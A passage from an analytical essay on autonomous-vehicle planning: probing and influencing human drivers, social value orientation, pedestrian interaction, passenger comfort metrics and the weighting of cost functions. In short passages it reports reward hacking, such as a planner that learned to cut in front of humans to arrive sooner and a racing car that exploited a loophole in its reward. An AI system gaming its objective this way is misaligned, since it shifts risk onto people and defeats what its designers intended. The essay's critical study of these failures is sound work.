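Here b_t is the car's set of probabilities at time t, and H is its entropy, which measures uncertainty. λ sets the weight on the car's ordinary goals, including avoiding collisions.

Suppose the car assigns equal probabilities to another driver being attentive or distracted, so its uncertainty has an entropy of 1 bit. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver behave the same way and it learns nothing. If it nudges towards her lane, an attentive driver might brake 80 per cent of the time and a distracted one 20 per cent. When she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 80 per cent. The entropy falls to 0.72 bits, so the car gains 0.28 bits of information from the nudge.

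*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) tested this on eight drivers aged 21 to 26. The drivers were told to watch the road in some runs and to play a game on a phone in others. The car probed them by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into a junction. Probing identified the driver's state more accurately than passive observation did, both when drivers were attentive and when they were distracted. The car also backed off from distracted drivers by returning to its lane or braking less sharply.

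One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers modeled a distracted driver by lowering the learned reward's weights on avoiding collisions. Lower weights describe someone who cares less about crashing, but a person looking at a phone cares as much as anyone and hasn't seen the car. The model would predict that she brakes once the danger is great enough, even though she might not brake at all. The researchers also assume that a driver's style stays fixed, though they acknowledge that probing might make a defensive driver aggressive. They did not test whether people accept being probed.

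### Games in which both drivers influence each other

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the leader-follower model treats the human as a pure follower who accommodates the car's whole trajectory and never tries to influence it. This can make the car undesirably aggressive. Real drivers do try to influence other cars. For example, a driver squeezing past a lorry at the last second may give up if the car ahead accelerates, or may force that car to brake.

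Their solution splits planning into two levels. A strategic planner looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using simplified physics. Starting with the final step, it calculates the car's best action in every situation, given the probability of each human response, then uses those results to evaluate the step before. It predicts the human's responses with the exponential choice model, in which she usually but not always takes the action with the highest value. She can respond afresh at every step, so the plan can't depend on her accepting all five seconds of it in advance.

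The calculation produces a table with a value V for each situation. A tactical planner then optimises the next half second with realistic physics, and adds the value of the situation it would end in:

R = Σ r(x, u_A, u_H) + V(x_end)

The car takes actions u_A and the human takes actions u_H. Fisac and colleagues computed a table of values in advance, so the car only has to look them up while driving.

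In their overtaking demonstration, the researchers gave the car a preference for being ahead of the human driver and a slightly higher target speed than hers. When the car comes up behind her in the left lane, the table gives a high value to the space directly behind her, so the car closes in to press her to move over. If she doesn't, it changes lanes and overtakes. Many people would call closing in like this tailgating, and it follows directly from the car's objective.

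The computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so Fisac and colleagues limited it to pairs. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) select only the road users that affect the car's decision, and these can include pedestrians and cyclists. They report less unnecessary waiting in simulated junction crossings than with games between pairs.

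### Social value orientation

These games still need a reward for the other driver, and a purely selfish one would never lead her to let anybody in. Psychologists describe how people weigh their own interests against others' with social value orientation (SVO), expressed as an angle θ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into a driving game:

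utility = cos(θ) · own reward + sin(θ) · the other's reward

A person is egoistic at 0°, prosocial at 45°, where both rewards count equally, and altruistic at 90°. A person at −45° is competitive and gains from the other's loss. According to psychological studies cited by Schwarting and colleagues, about half of people are prosocial and about 40 per cent are individualistic.

Suppose a car tries to merge in front of a driver on a motorway. If she keeps her speed, she loses nothing, but the merging car has to stop and loses 6. If she slows down, she loses 2 and the merging car loses nothing.

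| Driver | θ | Utility of keeping speed | Utility of easing off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 4.2 | −1.4 | Keeps speed |
| Egoistic | 0° | 0 | −2 | Keeps speed |
| Prosocial | 45° | −4.2 | −1.4 | Eases off |

She gives way at any angle above about 18°. If the car sees her ease off, it can rule out smaller angles, but it can't tell whether she is mildly or extremely considerate. Schwarting and colleagues get a finer estimate by comparing her full trajectory with the one predicted for each candidate angle. The car then plans for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own. This treats the two drivers symmetrically, with no leader.

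They tested its predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline assumed that each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction model | Mean squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| No interaction (baseline) | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

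The game alone contributes about 5 points of the reported 25 per cent gain, and adding the angle contributes the rest. The gain is measured in squared error, so in metres it is closer to 13 per cent. The researchers learned the drivers' reward functions from the same set of recordings, so the test doesn't show how well the method transfers to other roads. Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better driving, as Tran and colleagues found with other predictors. Schwarting and colleagues demonstrate the driving itself in simulations, including a left turn in which the car waits for an altruistic driver to slow down. The researchers told VentureBeat, in *MIT's AI scores driver egotism to make autonomous vehicles more assertive* (2019), that the system was not yet robust enough for public roads.

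The angle may describe the situation more than the driver. In one recorded merge, a driver's estimated angle was egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five and egoistic again once the other car had merged, which is too fast for a change in personality. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than other drivers, perhaps because their lane was ending. The estimate is only reliable while two cars are strongly interacting, so it is least reliable when the autonomous car has to decide whether to begin interacting.

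*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises the further objection that driving rewards don't divide neatly into "own" and "other's", because avoiding a crash benefits both drivers. If both rewards contain the same crash penalty, its total weight is cos(θ) + sin(θ). This is 1 for an egoist and 1.41 for a prosocial driver, but zero for a competitive driver at −45°. The formula would then treat the competitive driver as indifferent to crashing, which is almost certainly wrong and would predict her behavior badly when a collision is close.

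### Counting on other people to brake

All these planners are more efficient because they predict that people will make room. In the earlier example, where the car takes c metres of a driver's gap, the driver might be looking at her phone. The table includes two more planners. One assumes a 20 per cent chance that she won't react. The other assumes she will react, but subtracts her discomfort, b², from the car's reward.

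| Planner | Gap taken (m) | Her braking if she reacts (m/s²) | Danger if she reacts | Danger if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats her as a moving obstacle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Counts on her best response | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Allows for inattention | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Counts on her response, but pays for her braking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The planner that relies on the human driver's best response shifts risk to her. It saves time because she brakes, and if she doesn't, the danger is 16 times what the most cautious planner would have caused. If she does brake, the driver behind her also has to react, and the game doesn't include that driver.

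Allowing for inattention improves the forecast, but the car's objective stays selfish unless the car is also penalised for her braking. Even with a perfect forecast, a selfish planner could take 4 metres from every attentive driver. A more accurate model of people makes that problem worse, because the car can tell more reliably who will give way. Cars that estimate SVO could learn to cut in front of considerate drivers and wait for aggressive ones. Across a fleet of thousands, this could happen all day, and the most considerate people would be delayed the most.

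The car can also influence people to speed its own progress, without anyone having intended it to. One behaviour that Sadigh and colleagues' optimisation found was merging in front of a human to reach the car's goal faster. This is reward hacking if the designers wanted smooth cooperation but wrote a reward for speed and collision avoidance.

Fisac and colleagues say that solving a game doesn't by itself make a car aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the objective. Designers can penalise the car for making others manoeuvre abruptly. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) adds a courtesy cost towards the human driver, weighted by a social value orientation (SVO) angle between 0° and 45°. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the car an angle between 0° and 90° so that it yields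 to a pedestrian when necessary to avoid danger. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Mixed-autonomy Traffic* (2022) reports that neither extreme of SVO works best and warns against expecting human drivers to cooperate.

Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, defends influence more directly. She argues that it makes cars more efficient and in many settings safer, and that human drivers already nudge into a lane to make others slow down. This is a fair point, because a car that never influences anyone may never merge. But the evidence for safety comes from simulators. Setting the courtesy weight also means choosing whose time and risk count, and some of the delay and risk will fall on people who had no part in that choice.

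### Pedestrians and the car that always yields

A car can also yield too readily. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball compared crossing the street to the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way, but the worst outcome is when neither does. Human drivers might be distracted, drunk or reckless, so pedestrians usually wait. If pedestrians know that an autonomous car will always stop, they can step out whenever they like.

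Say a pedestrian gains 5 by crossing at once and loses 1,000 if the car hits her. With a probability p that the driver fails to stop, crossing is worth it when:

5(1 − p) − 1000p > 0

This holds when p is below about 0.5 per cent. If 2 per cent of human drivers would fail to stop, she waits. If she believes that autonomous cars always stop, she crosses every time, and the car may hardly move on a busy street.

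But her belief might be wrong. No objective can shorten a car's stopping distance, and a car travelling at 40 km/h can't stop in time for someone who steps out 10 metres ahead of it. Anyone who has seen an autonomous car fail to notice a person also has reason to wait. The incentive to step out is therefore strongest where cars are slow and visible, which is also where exploiting them is least dangerous.

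Designers can't remove the incentive completely, either. To deter people who are willing to step out, they would have to make people believe the car won't stop, and no acceptable objective would let it keep going when someone is in its way. The car can be assertive earlier, for example by moving off promptly when nobody has started to cross, but it must still yield to someone in the road.

Exploitation slows passengers down but lets pedestrians cross more freely, so whether it is a failure depends on whose interests count. Millard-Ball saw a possible benefit in streets that favour people on foot, but also a risk that slow journeys would put people off autonomous cars.

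Excessive caution may also make driving less safe. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving autonomous cars, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the autonomous car in 57 per cent of cases. They attribute many of these crashes to the human driver not anticipating the car's behaviour. The figure is from 2018 and comes without a comparable rate for human-driven cars, so it is suggestive at best.

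### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo's cars had a reputation for extreme politeness. They would let others go first at stop signs and let in drivers who were trying to get around a turning car. Bindley (2025) reported that this had changed in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He gave a public reason, that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and a commercial one, that the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

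Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it in a crosswalk. This surprised him, and he concluded that someone had made the software more aggressive. By his account, the car was not about to hit him, so an objective that counts only collisions and lost time would not have penalized it for moving off. Such an objective would also leave out his alarm and the chance that he would turn back for something he had dropped.

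Other people told Bindley about similar behaviour. One driver saw two Waymos changing lanes in formation in a tunnel. A regular passenger said the cars now got closer to other vehicles than a human driver would, but she also found them far more useful downtown, where one had once left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. At a four-way stop, a Waymo pulled away alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. These anecdotes come from people who noticed something unusual, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

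Ludwick declined to discuss specific incidents, but said that road rules can conflict. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so the cars now cross the line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as a human would. Crossing the line is sensible behind a stopped truck, but Waymo's school-bus recall involved the same kind of trade-off.

Waymo reported that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, and a spokeswoman said they had driven 100 million driverless miles across five cities. This is substantial evidence about the fleet's overall safety, but it can't isolate the effect of the new style, because the total includes years of cautious driving. Serious crashes are also too rare to reveal a small change quickly. Rates of near misses and of other people braking hard for a Waymo, before and after the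 updates, would be more informative, but Bindley's article doesn't give them.

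## Measuring comfort for passengers and pedestrians

Crash statistics would not include the alarm that Marc Schreiber felt when a Waymo started moving behind him, or a passenger's nausea. For a planner to account for such feelings, its designers need a measurable proxy for them. Most proxies describe the car's own motion, because the planner can calculate that in advance for every candidate trajectory.

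### Acceleration and jerk

A passenger feels acceleration as a push from the seat or a pull from the belt. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, feels like a jolt. A car braking at a steady 3 m/s² has no jerk, but it has a burst of jerk when the brakes come on.

De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, measured how much acceleration people will tolerate. They seated 23 people in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform and gave each 136 short pushes in four directions. Participants kept their eyes closed and scored the discomfort of every push, then matched their scores to words from "excellent" to "terrible". For forward pushes, the typical rating was "good" up to 0.89 m/s², "so-so" up to 1.23 m/s² and "terrible" above 2.12 m/s². For sideways pushes, each threshold was 0.25 m/s² lower.

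Higher jerk was slightly more comfortable on average, although most cost functions treat it as less comfortable. In this experiment, higher jerk also meant a shorter push, and some participants said the shortest pushes ended too quickly to bother them. Others disliked the stronger kick. Higher jerk increased discomfort for 6 of the 23 participants and reduced it for 12, so a single jerk penalty can't suit everyone.

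De Winkel and colleagues also review older limits, including Hoberock's for public transport, Förstberg's for Swedish trains and those in ISO 22179, a standard for adaptive cruise control. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, by Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), cites Scherer and colleagues' test of an automated car stopping from 30 km/h. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) gives limits only for jerk.

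| Origin of the limit | Acceleration or braking (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoberock, 1976 | 1.08–1.47 acceptable | Above 2.94 unlikely to be acceptable |
| Förstberg, 2000 (sideways, 50% threshold) | 1.18 | 0.6 |
| Scherer and colleagues, 2016 | Braking up to 1.0 recommended | – |
| De Winkel and colleagues (forward, "so-so") | 1.23 | No clear limit |
| *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* | – | 1 comfortable, 2 acceptable |
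| ISO 22179 | Braking up to 3.5–5, depending on speed | 2.5–5, depending on speed |

The acceleration limits derived from passenger data agree fairly well with each other. The cruise-control standard allows braking about three to four times as hard, and de Winkel and colleagues note that the standard gives no empirical basis for its numbers.

The jerk limits vary more, partly because researchers smooth their data differently. If braking increases by 1 m/s² within a tenth of a second, the jerk is 10 m/s³. Averaged over one second, the same jolt measures 1 m/s³, which counts as comfortable. A jerk limit therefore means little without a description of the filter used to measure it.

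Horn and colleagues drove 36 people around a closed track in an automated VW Golf that slowed for bends, a speed limit and a stop sign. Two of its braking profiles peaked at 1.0 m/s² and the third at 1.5 m/s². All three had mean ratings above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, although these peaks fall in the simulator study's "so-so" or "bad" ranges. Predictability might explain the difference. The Golf slowed for the same bends and signs on every lap, while the pushes in the simulator came in random order, and participants there said that not knowing what would happen next was uncomfortable in itself. A view of the road doesn't explain the difference, because the Golf's passengers played a game on a phone for half of the drives and their ratings did not change significantly.

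### An early and a late stop from 50 km/h

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has to stop at a crosswalk. It increases its braking over one second, holds it steady, then releases it over one second. If it starts braking at speed v and distance d from the crosswalk, the stop takes T = 2d/v seconds and the peak deceleration is v/(T − 1). The jerk has the same numerical value because the deceleration builds up over one second.

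| | Early stop | Late stop |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which braking starts | 100 m | 30 m |
| Time spent braking | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |
| Peak deceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |
| Peak jerk | 1.0 m/s³ | 4.2 m/s³ |
| Jerk cost, ∫ j² dt | 2.1 | 35 |
| Acceleration cost, ∫ a² dt | 14 | 52 |

The usual jerk cost is the integral of squared jerk over the whole trajectory. Squaring gives one hard jolt more weight than several mild ones, so the late stop's jerk cost is 16 times the early stop's. But jerk is nonzero only in the first and last second of each stop. For the 2.3 seconds in between, the late-stopping car brakes at a steady 4.2 m/s² and adds nothing to the jerk cost, even though the passenger is pressed against the seat belt.

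Designers can cover that gap with a cost on acceleration. By that measure the late stop is only 3.7 times as bad, so the choice of term changes how strongly the planner prefers to brake early. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) first divides each acceleration by its highest permitted value, so that braking and cornering are on the same scale:

J_a = ½ · [(a_x / a_x,lim)² + (a_y / a_y,max)²]

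Here a_x is acceleration along the road and a_y is sideways acceleration. The early stop takes 5 seconds longer to cover the last 100 metres. Designers could ask passengers how much added comfort would justify the extra time, but they seldom have. The 2018 review *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* found that most planners limit forces and jerk directly, and that few reports had checked their assumptions on live test subjects.

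### Vibration and motion sickness

Rough roads and engines shake people many times a second, and some frequencies bother them more than others. ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997), usually known as ISO 2631-1, covers this. Its method passes the measured acceleration through a filter that amplifies the frequencies people are most sensitive to, then takes the root mean square of the result, a_w:

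RMS = √( (1/T) ∫ a_w(t)² dt )

The standard uses frequencies from 0.5 to 80 Hz for comfort and from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz for motion sickness.

The standard's vibration model works badly for braking and lane changes. When de Winkel and colleagues used it to predict their participants' ratings, it explained a median of 24 per cent of the variation. A statistical model based on peak acceleration, jerk, direction and the shape of the push explained 75 per cent. The comparison favours the statistical model, which had more inputs and was fitted to the same ratings. Still, the vibration model predicted that discomfort would rise with frequency, whereas participants' discomfort ratings fell.

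Motion sickness comes from much slower movement. *An eco-driving approach for ride comfort improvement* (2025) puts the main range at 0.1 to 0.3 Hz, or one cycle every three to ten seconds, which is typical of stop-and-go traffic or a winding road. The standard measure is the motion sickness dose value, where a_f is acceleration after a filter for that range:

MSDV = √( ∫ a_f(t)² dt )

Unlike the root mean square, the dose is not averaged over time, so it keeps growing during the ride. With the same motion, a ride four times as long produces twice the dose.

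A car can therefore meet every limit on acceleration and jerk and still make people ill. Suppose it speeds up and slows down gently in a five-second cycle, with a peak acceleration of 0.6 m/s² and a peak jerk of 0.75 m/s³. Both are within the comfort thresholds above, but the cycle's frequency is 0.2 Hz, in the middle of the sickness range. Many passengers would notice symptoms within minutes. Of the 36 people in Horn and colleagues' study, 15 said that reading or using a phone on a curved road made them feel sick after one to five minutes.

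A planner could penalise the filtered motion at every instant. *Optimal speed profile on a given road for motion sickness reduction* (2020) points out a drawback, which is that the car then slows down even on trips too short to make anyone sick. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* instead penalises the passenger's predicted sickness, M, on a scale called MISC that runs from 0 for no symptoms to 10 for vomiting:

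J_M = α · h(z) + (1 − α) · M / M_max, with h(z) = 6z⁵ − 15z⁴ + 10z³

The variable z rises from 0 to 1 as M moves between two chosen levels, and h turns that rise into a smooth step. With levels of 2 and 6 and an α of 0.8 (values invented for this example), the cost is 0.04 at a sickness of 2, 0.48 at 4 and 0.92 at 6. The planner can drive briskly while the passenger feels fine but has to drive more gently as symptoms approach.

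The prediction of M is the least reliable part. *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles* notes that existing measures leave out vision, anticipation and the direction the passenger is facing. They would therefore give the same dose for someone watching the road as for someone reading.

### What smoothness leaves out

Passengers also judge what is happening outside the car. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes work that traces discomfort to unwanted body movement, such as from sharp braking, and to perceived danger, such as being too close to the car in front. The experiment behind this work had only two passengers, but the distinction is easy to check against the formulas. A car that follows a lorry at a steady 90 km/h with a gap of 5 metres has zero acceleration and zero jerk, so it scores as perfectly comfortable even though the passenger may be terrified.

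Late braking has the same problem. The late stop above scores the same whether it ends 10 metres from a stationary lorry or half a metre from it. In Horn and colleagues' interviews, passengers more often said that the profile with the 1.5 m/s² peak started braking "too late". Their comfort ratings for the three profiles did not differ significantly, but significantly more passengers ranked the gentler chauffeur-style profile first than the harder one. In the test by Scherer and colleagues, by contrast, passengers thought that a gradual stop with a peak of 0.81 m/s² started too early, and found it less pleasant than a later, linear one with a peak of 1.35 m/s².

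A comfort limit can also prevent manoeuvres that the car needs for safety. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train driving programs on 80,000 recorded scenes, then tested them on another 10,000. One program could accelerate and steer as abruptly as the simulator allowed. Hard limits restricted others to movements within a set comfort range. The table gives the results for the best-known unconstrained version and for the researchers' method of enforcing the limits.

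| Limits on acceleration and jerk | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Loose (extremes of human driving) | 96.9% | 1.65% |
| Tight (comfortable for a seated passenger) | 92.7% | 2.27% |

Collisions rose more than threefold with the loose limits and nearly fivefold with the tight ones, but the baseline without limits was unrealistically safe. In that baseline, the program left even the loose comfort range in well over a quarter of its steps, and its worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. A real car might not be able to perform some of the maneuvers that avoided collisions. The difference between the loose and tight limits is better evidence because both stay within what human drivers do. It shows that protecting a passenger's comfort can make other people less safe.

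Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest that developers who want a wider margin for emergencies can choose looser comfort limits. The alternative is a penalty for discomfort, which the planner can incur when a collision would carry a larger one, but then the outcome depends on the weights. Either way, someone has to decide when the car should disregard comfort. The software in Uber's 2018 test car, for example, restricted hard braking.

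### Comfort beside a moving machine

People outside the car don't feel its acceleration, so designers need other measures of their comfort. The simplest are how close the car passes and how fast it approaches. Time to collision combines distance and speed, but it is undefined when the car's path and the pedestrian's never meet, even if the car will miss the pedestrian by only a metre.

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, use a variant that avoids this. Projected time to collision divides the distance between two road users by the rate at which that distance is shrinking:

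t = ‖d‖² / (d · v)

Here d is the vector from the pedestrian to the vehicle, and v is the pedestrian's velocity relative to the vehicle. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s will pass 3 metres to the side of a stationary pedestrian. When the car is 20 metres short of the pedestrian, measured along the road, t is 2.0 seconds. At 3 metres short, t reaches its minimum of 0.6 seconds, then rises again as the car draws level.

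In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) tested how well such measures match people's reported comfort. Thirty-two volunteers each walked five times along a 3.2-metre-wide corridor towards a small wheeled robot and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The robot moved at 1.4 m/s for half of them and 2.8 m/s for the rest. The average rating was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one.

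Minimum projected time to collision had the strongest link with comfort (a distance correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship). Minimum distance and speed followed at 0.22 and 0.21. The link with sideways distance was not statistically significant.

The researchers then built predictors that label each encounter as comfortable (a rating of 4 or 5) or not. One used only minimum distance, with a cut-off of 1 metre, and another used only projected time to collision, with a cut-off of 0.7 seconds. A composite predictor added up points for six measures: those two, the robot's speed, its sideways distance, the sharpest curve in its path, and its distance when the projected time to collision was shortest.

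| Composite predictor's label | Person was comfortable | Person was uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 64 | 18 |
| Uncomfortable | 31 | 32 |

When the predictor predicted "comfortable", the odds that the person was comfortable were 64 to 18, compared with 31 to 32 otherwise. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.67. The ratio was 2.28 for distance alone and 2.03 for projected time alone.

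The composite was right in 96 of 145 encounters, only one more than if it had always predicted "comfortable". It also missed 18 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters, which matter most for planning. Jafari and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same data they tested them on, as they acknowledge, so results with new people would probably be worse. The volunteers were aged 23 to 41, and most were already familiar with robots.

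A pavement robot is smaller and slower than a car and far less likely to kill someone it hits, and the robot study's numbers don't transfer to cars either. For a straight pass, the minimum projected time is twice the sideways distance divided by the speed, so a car at 50 km/h would have to stay 4.9 metres away from a pedestrian to reach the study's 0.7 seconds. On an ordinary street it might pass at 1.5 metres, which gives 0.2 seconds, and most people on the pavement would not be bothered. They expect the car to stay on its side of the kerb, which the formula doesn't take into account.

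The general idea may transfer better than the cut-offs. In *Stability and Comfort*, Jafari and colleagues tested a robot that navigated by social forces based on either distance or projected time to collision. People found the time-to-collision version more comfortable, although it was slower. They preferred a robot steered by a human operator to both.

### Braking that pedestrians can read

At a crosswalk, a pedestrian needs to know whether the car will stop. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people base their decisions mainly on a vehicle's speed, distance and rolling motion. The car's movement is therefore already a signal. Roboticists call motion legible when it lets an observer infer early what the machine will do.

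The two stops from 50 km/h differ sharply in this respect. At 30 metres from the crosswalk, the early-braking car has slowed to 28 km/h, while the late-braking car is still travelling at 50 km/h.

Bayes' rule shows how much a pedestrian could learn from whether an approaching car has slowed. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the car will yield. She knows from experience that 70 per cent of cars that yield have slowed below 35 km/h by the 30-metre point, compared with only 5 per cent of cars that don't yield. If the car has slowed below that speed by then, her estimate that it will yield rises to 93 per cent. If it hasn't, her estimate drops to 24 per cent, even if the planner has already decided to stop.

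How much a pedestrian can infer from a car slowing down depends on what other cars do. If autonomous cars slowed down at crosswalks as a precaution, including 60 per cent of the times when they then drove on, slowing would raise her estimate that a car will yield only to 54 per cent. Early braking is comfortable for passengers and helpful to pedestrians, but a planner that slows the car when it is not going to yield makes the signal less useful for everyone.

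### Lights and displays

Some designers add an external display, such as a light strip or a text panel, to show what the car is about to do. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues in which 51 people crossed a one-lane road in front of automated cars. People started crossing earlier and felt safer when the cars had displays. But when only some of the cars had displays, people became more cautious around those without one, so equipping only part of a fleet could make people trust the other cars less.

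*Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 153 people about what they would do in front of a fully automated car. When the car had no display, 41 per cent said they would wait for it to stop before crossing, compared with 30 per cent when it had one. Participants only answered a questionnaire and did not have to step into a road.

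Other results are weaker. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* cites earlier research in which displays shortened a crossing by around one second, and suggests that this may not justify the cost. In the virtual-reality study *eHMI for All* (2026), none of the conditions tested significantly changed pedestrians' total time. Distraction did affect their wait before stepping out, which averaged 18.1 seconds in the most disruptive condition and 14.4 seconds with no distraction.

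Displays seem to make people more confident and sometimes a little faster. The evidence that they make anyone safer is much weaker, because virtual traffic can't injure people and most of these studies measure willingness to cross. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study of multi-lane streets, acknowledges that most of its participants were young students, that they crossed alone and that the experiment did not consider vehicle speed. Clear braking deserves higher priority than displays because people already use it as a cue and, unlike a light, it also reduces the harm if the pedestrian or the car has made a mistake.

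A pedestrian's confidence can be dangerous on a street with more than one lane. *Wait or cross?* also describes an experiment by Dommes and colleagues, in which 30 younger and 30 older people crossed a virtual two-lane street. Participants hesitated in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. But when an automated car gave way in the near lane while a human-driven car approached in the far one, they tended to accept shorter gaps. By correctly giving way, the automated car may have led people into the path of a driver who was not going to stop.

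A planner rewarded whenever pedestrians crossed promptly would score well in that scene. To avoid this, its designers would have to include the far lane in the objective, for example by withholding any "safe to cross" signal while another vehicle is approaching. Pedestrians can also feel endangered when they are safe, as when a car stops in time but brakes so late that a pedestrian jumps back. Designers need ratings as well as collision counts, because a collision count would not record her fright.

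Average ratings also leave out people who avoided the encounter. Suppose eight of ten people at a crosswalk cross in front of the car and rate it 4.5 out of 5, while the other two wait until it has gone and are never asked. The average is 4.5, but it would be 3.8 if those two had each given a 1. In the corridor experiment, everyone had agreed to walk towards the robot, so the ratings can't include anyone who would have refused. On a real street, the people most afraid of the car may take another route, which would raise the average rating.

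## Combining safety, progress and comfort in one cost function

The weights in a cost function act as rates of exchange between delay, discomfort and danger.

### Every weight sets an accepted risk

In this invented example, a car approaching a crosswalk can keep its speed, slow down or stop. The cost of each option is:

J = delay in seconds + 0.5 × discomfort + w × collision probability

| Option | Delay (s) | Discomfort | Collision probability | J at w = 1,000 | J at w = 10,000 | J at w = 100,000 |
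|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | **1** | 10 | 100 |
| Slow down | 2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 2.6 | **3.5** | 12.5 |
| Stop | 6 | 2 | 0.00001 | 7.01 | 7.1 | **8** |

Slowing down adds 2.5 to the cost through delay and discomfort and lowers the collision probability by 0.0009, so it is worthwhile once the collision weight w is above about 2,800. Stopping adds another 4.5 and lowers the probability by only a further 0.00009, so it is worthwhile over slowing down only if w is above 50,000.

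When designers choose a value of w, they therefore accept a particular risk, knowingly or not. At w = 10,000, a collision counts the same as 10,000 seconds of delay, which is less than three hours. With that value, a fleet that met this scene 3,000 times a day would hit someone about every three days. At w = 1,000 it would hit three people a day, and at w = 100,000 about one a month.

A planner without explicit weights also accepts some level of risk. *Ethics2vec* (2025) describes a way to estimate that level from a car's behaviour, by comparing the accident risk added by speeding up with the reduction in the risk of arriving late.

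### Eight checks on published reward functions

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 reinforcement learning papers published from 2017 to 2020. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the researchers for information the papers left out. They proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Problem | Result |
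|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward covers how the car drives, not only what the drive achieves | 13 of 19 papers did this |
| 2. Order of preference | The drive that people consider worse scores higher | 7 of 9 testable rewards scored a drive ending in a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old's estimated crash rate |
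| 4. Loopholes | A trained car repeats unwanted behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car stuck to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing terms | The reward omits something people care about | No count |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car drives well | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
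| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a drive | 9 of 10 papers |

The audit covered only research systems, so it doesn't show what commercial fleets optimise. One of the nine testable rewards came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

### Reward shaping

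Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide a learner towards good behaviour. Designers are tempted to use it because much of the value of a drive comes at the end. A car that learns by trial and error may crash many times before it first reaches a destination, and until then it learns nothing from a reward for arriving. Some of the shaping rewards in the audited papers were odd. One penalised any steering away from straight ahead, and another penalised having the turn signal on.

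Ordinary cost terms also involve trade-offs. For example, a penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues respond that people do want to save fuel, so with the right weights the planner uses more fuel whenever the added safety is worth it. By contrast, nobody wants straight steering for its own sake, so a planner makes the drive worse if it sacrifices anything else to steer straight.

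Designers can add hints without changing which behaviour is best. The standard method, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the destination. The car's extra reward is the change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

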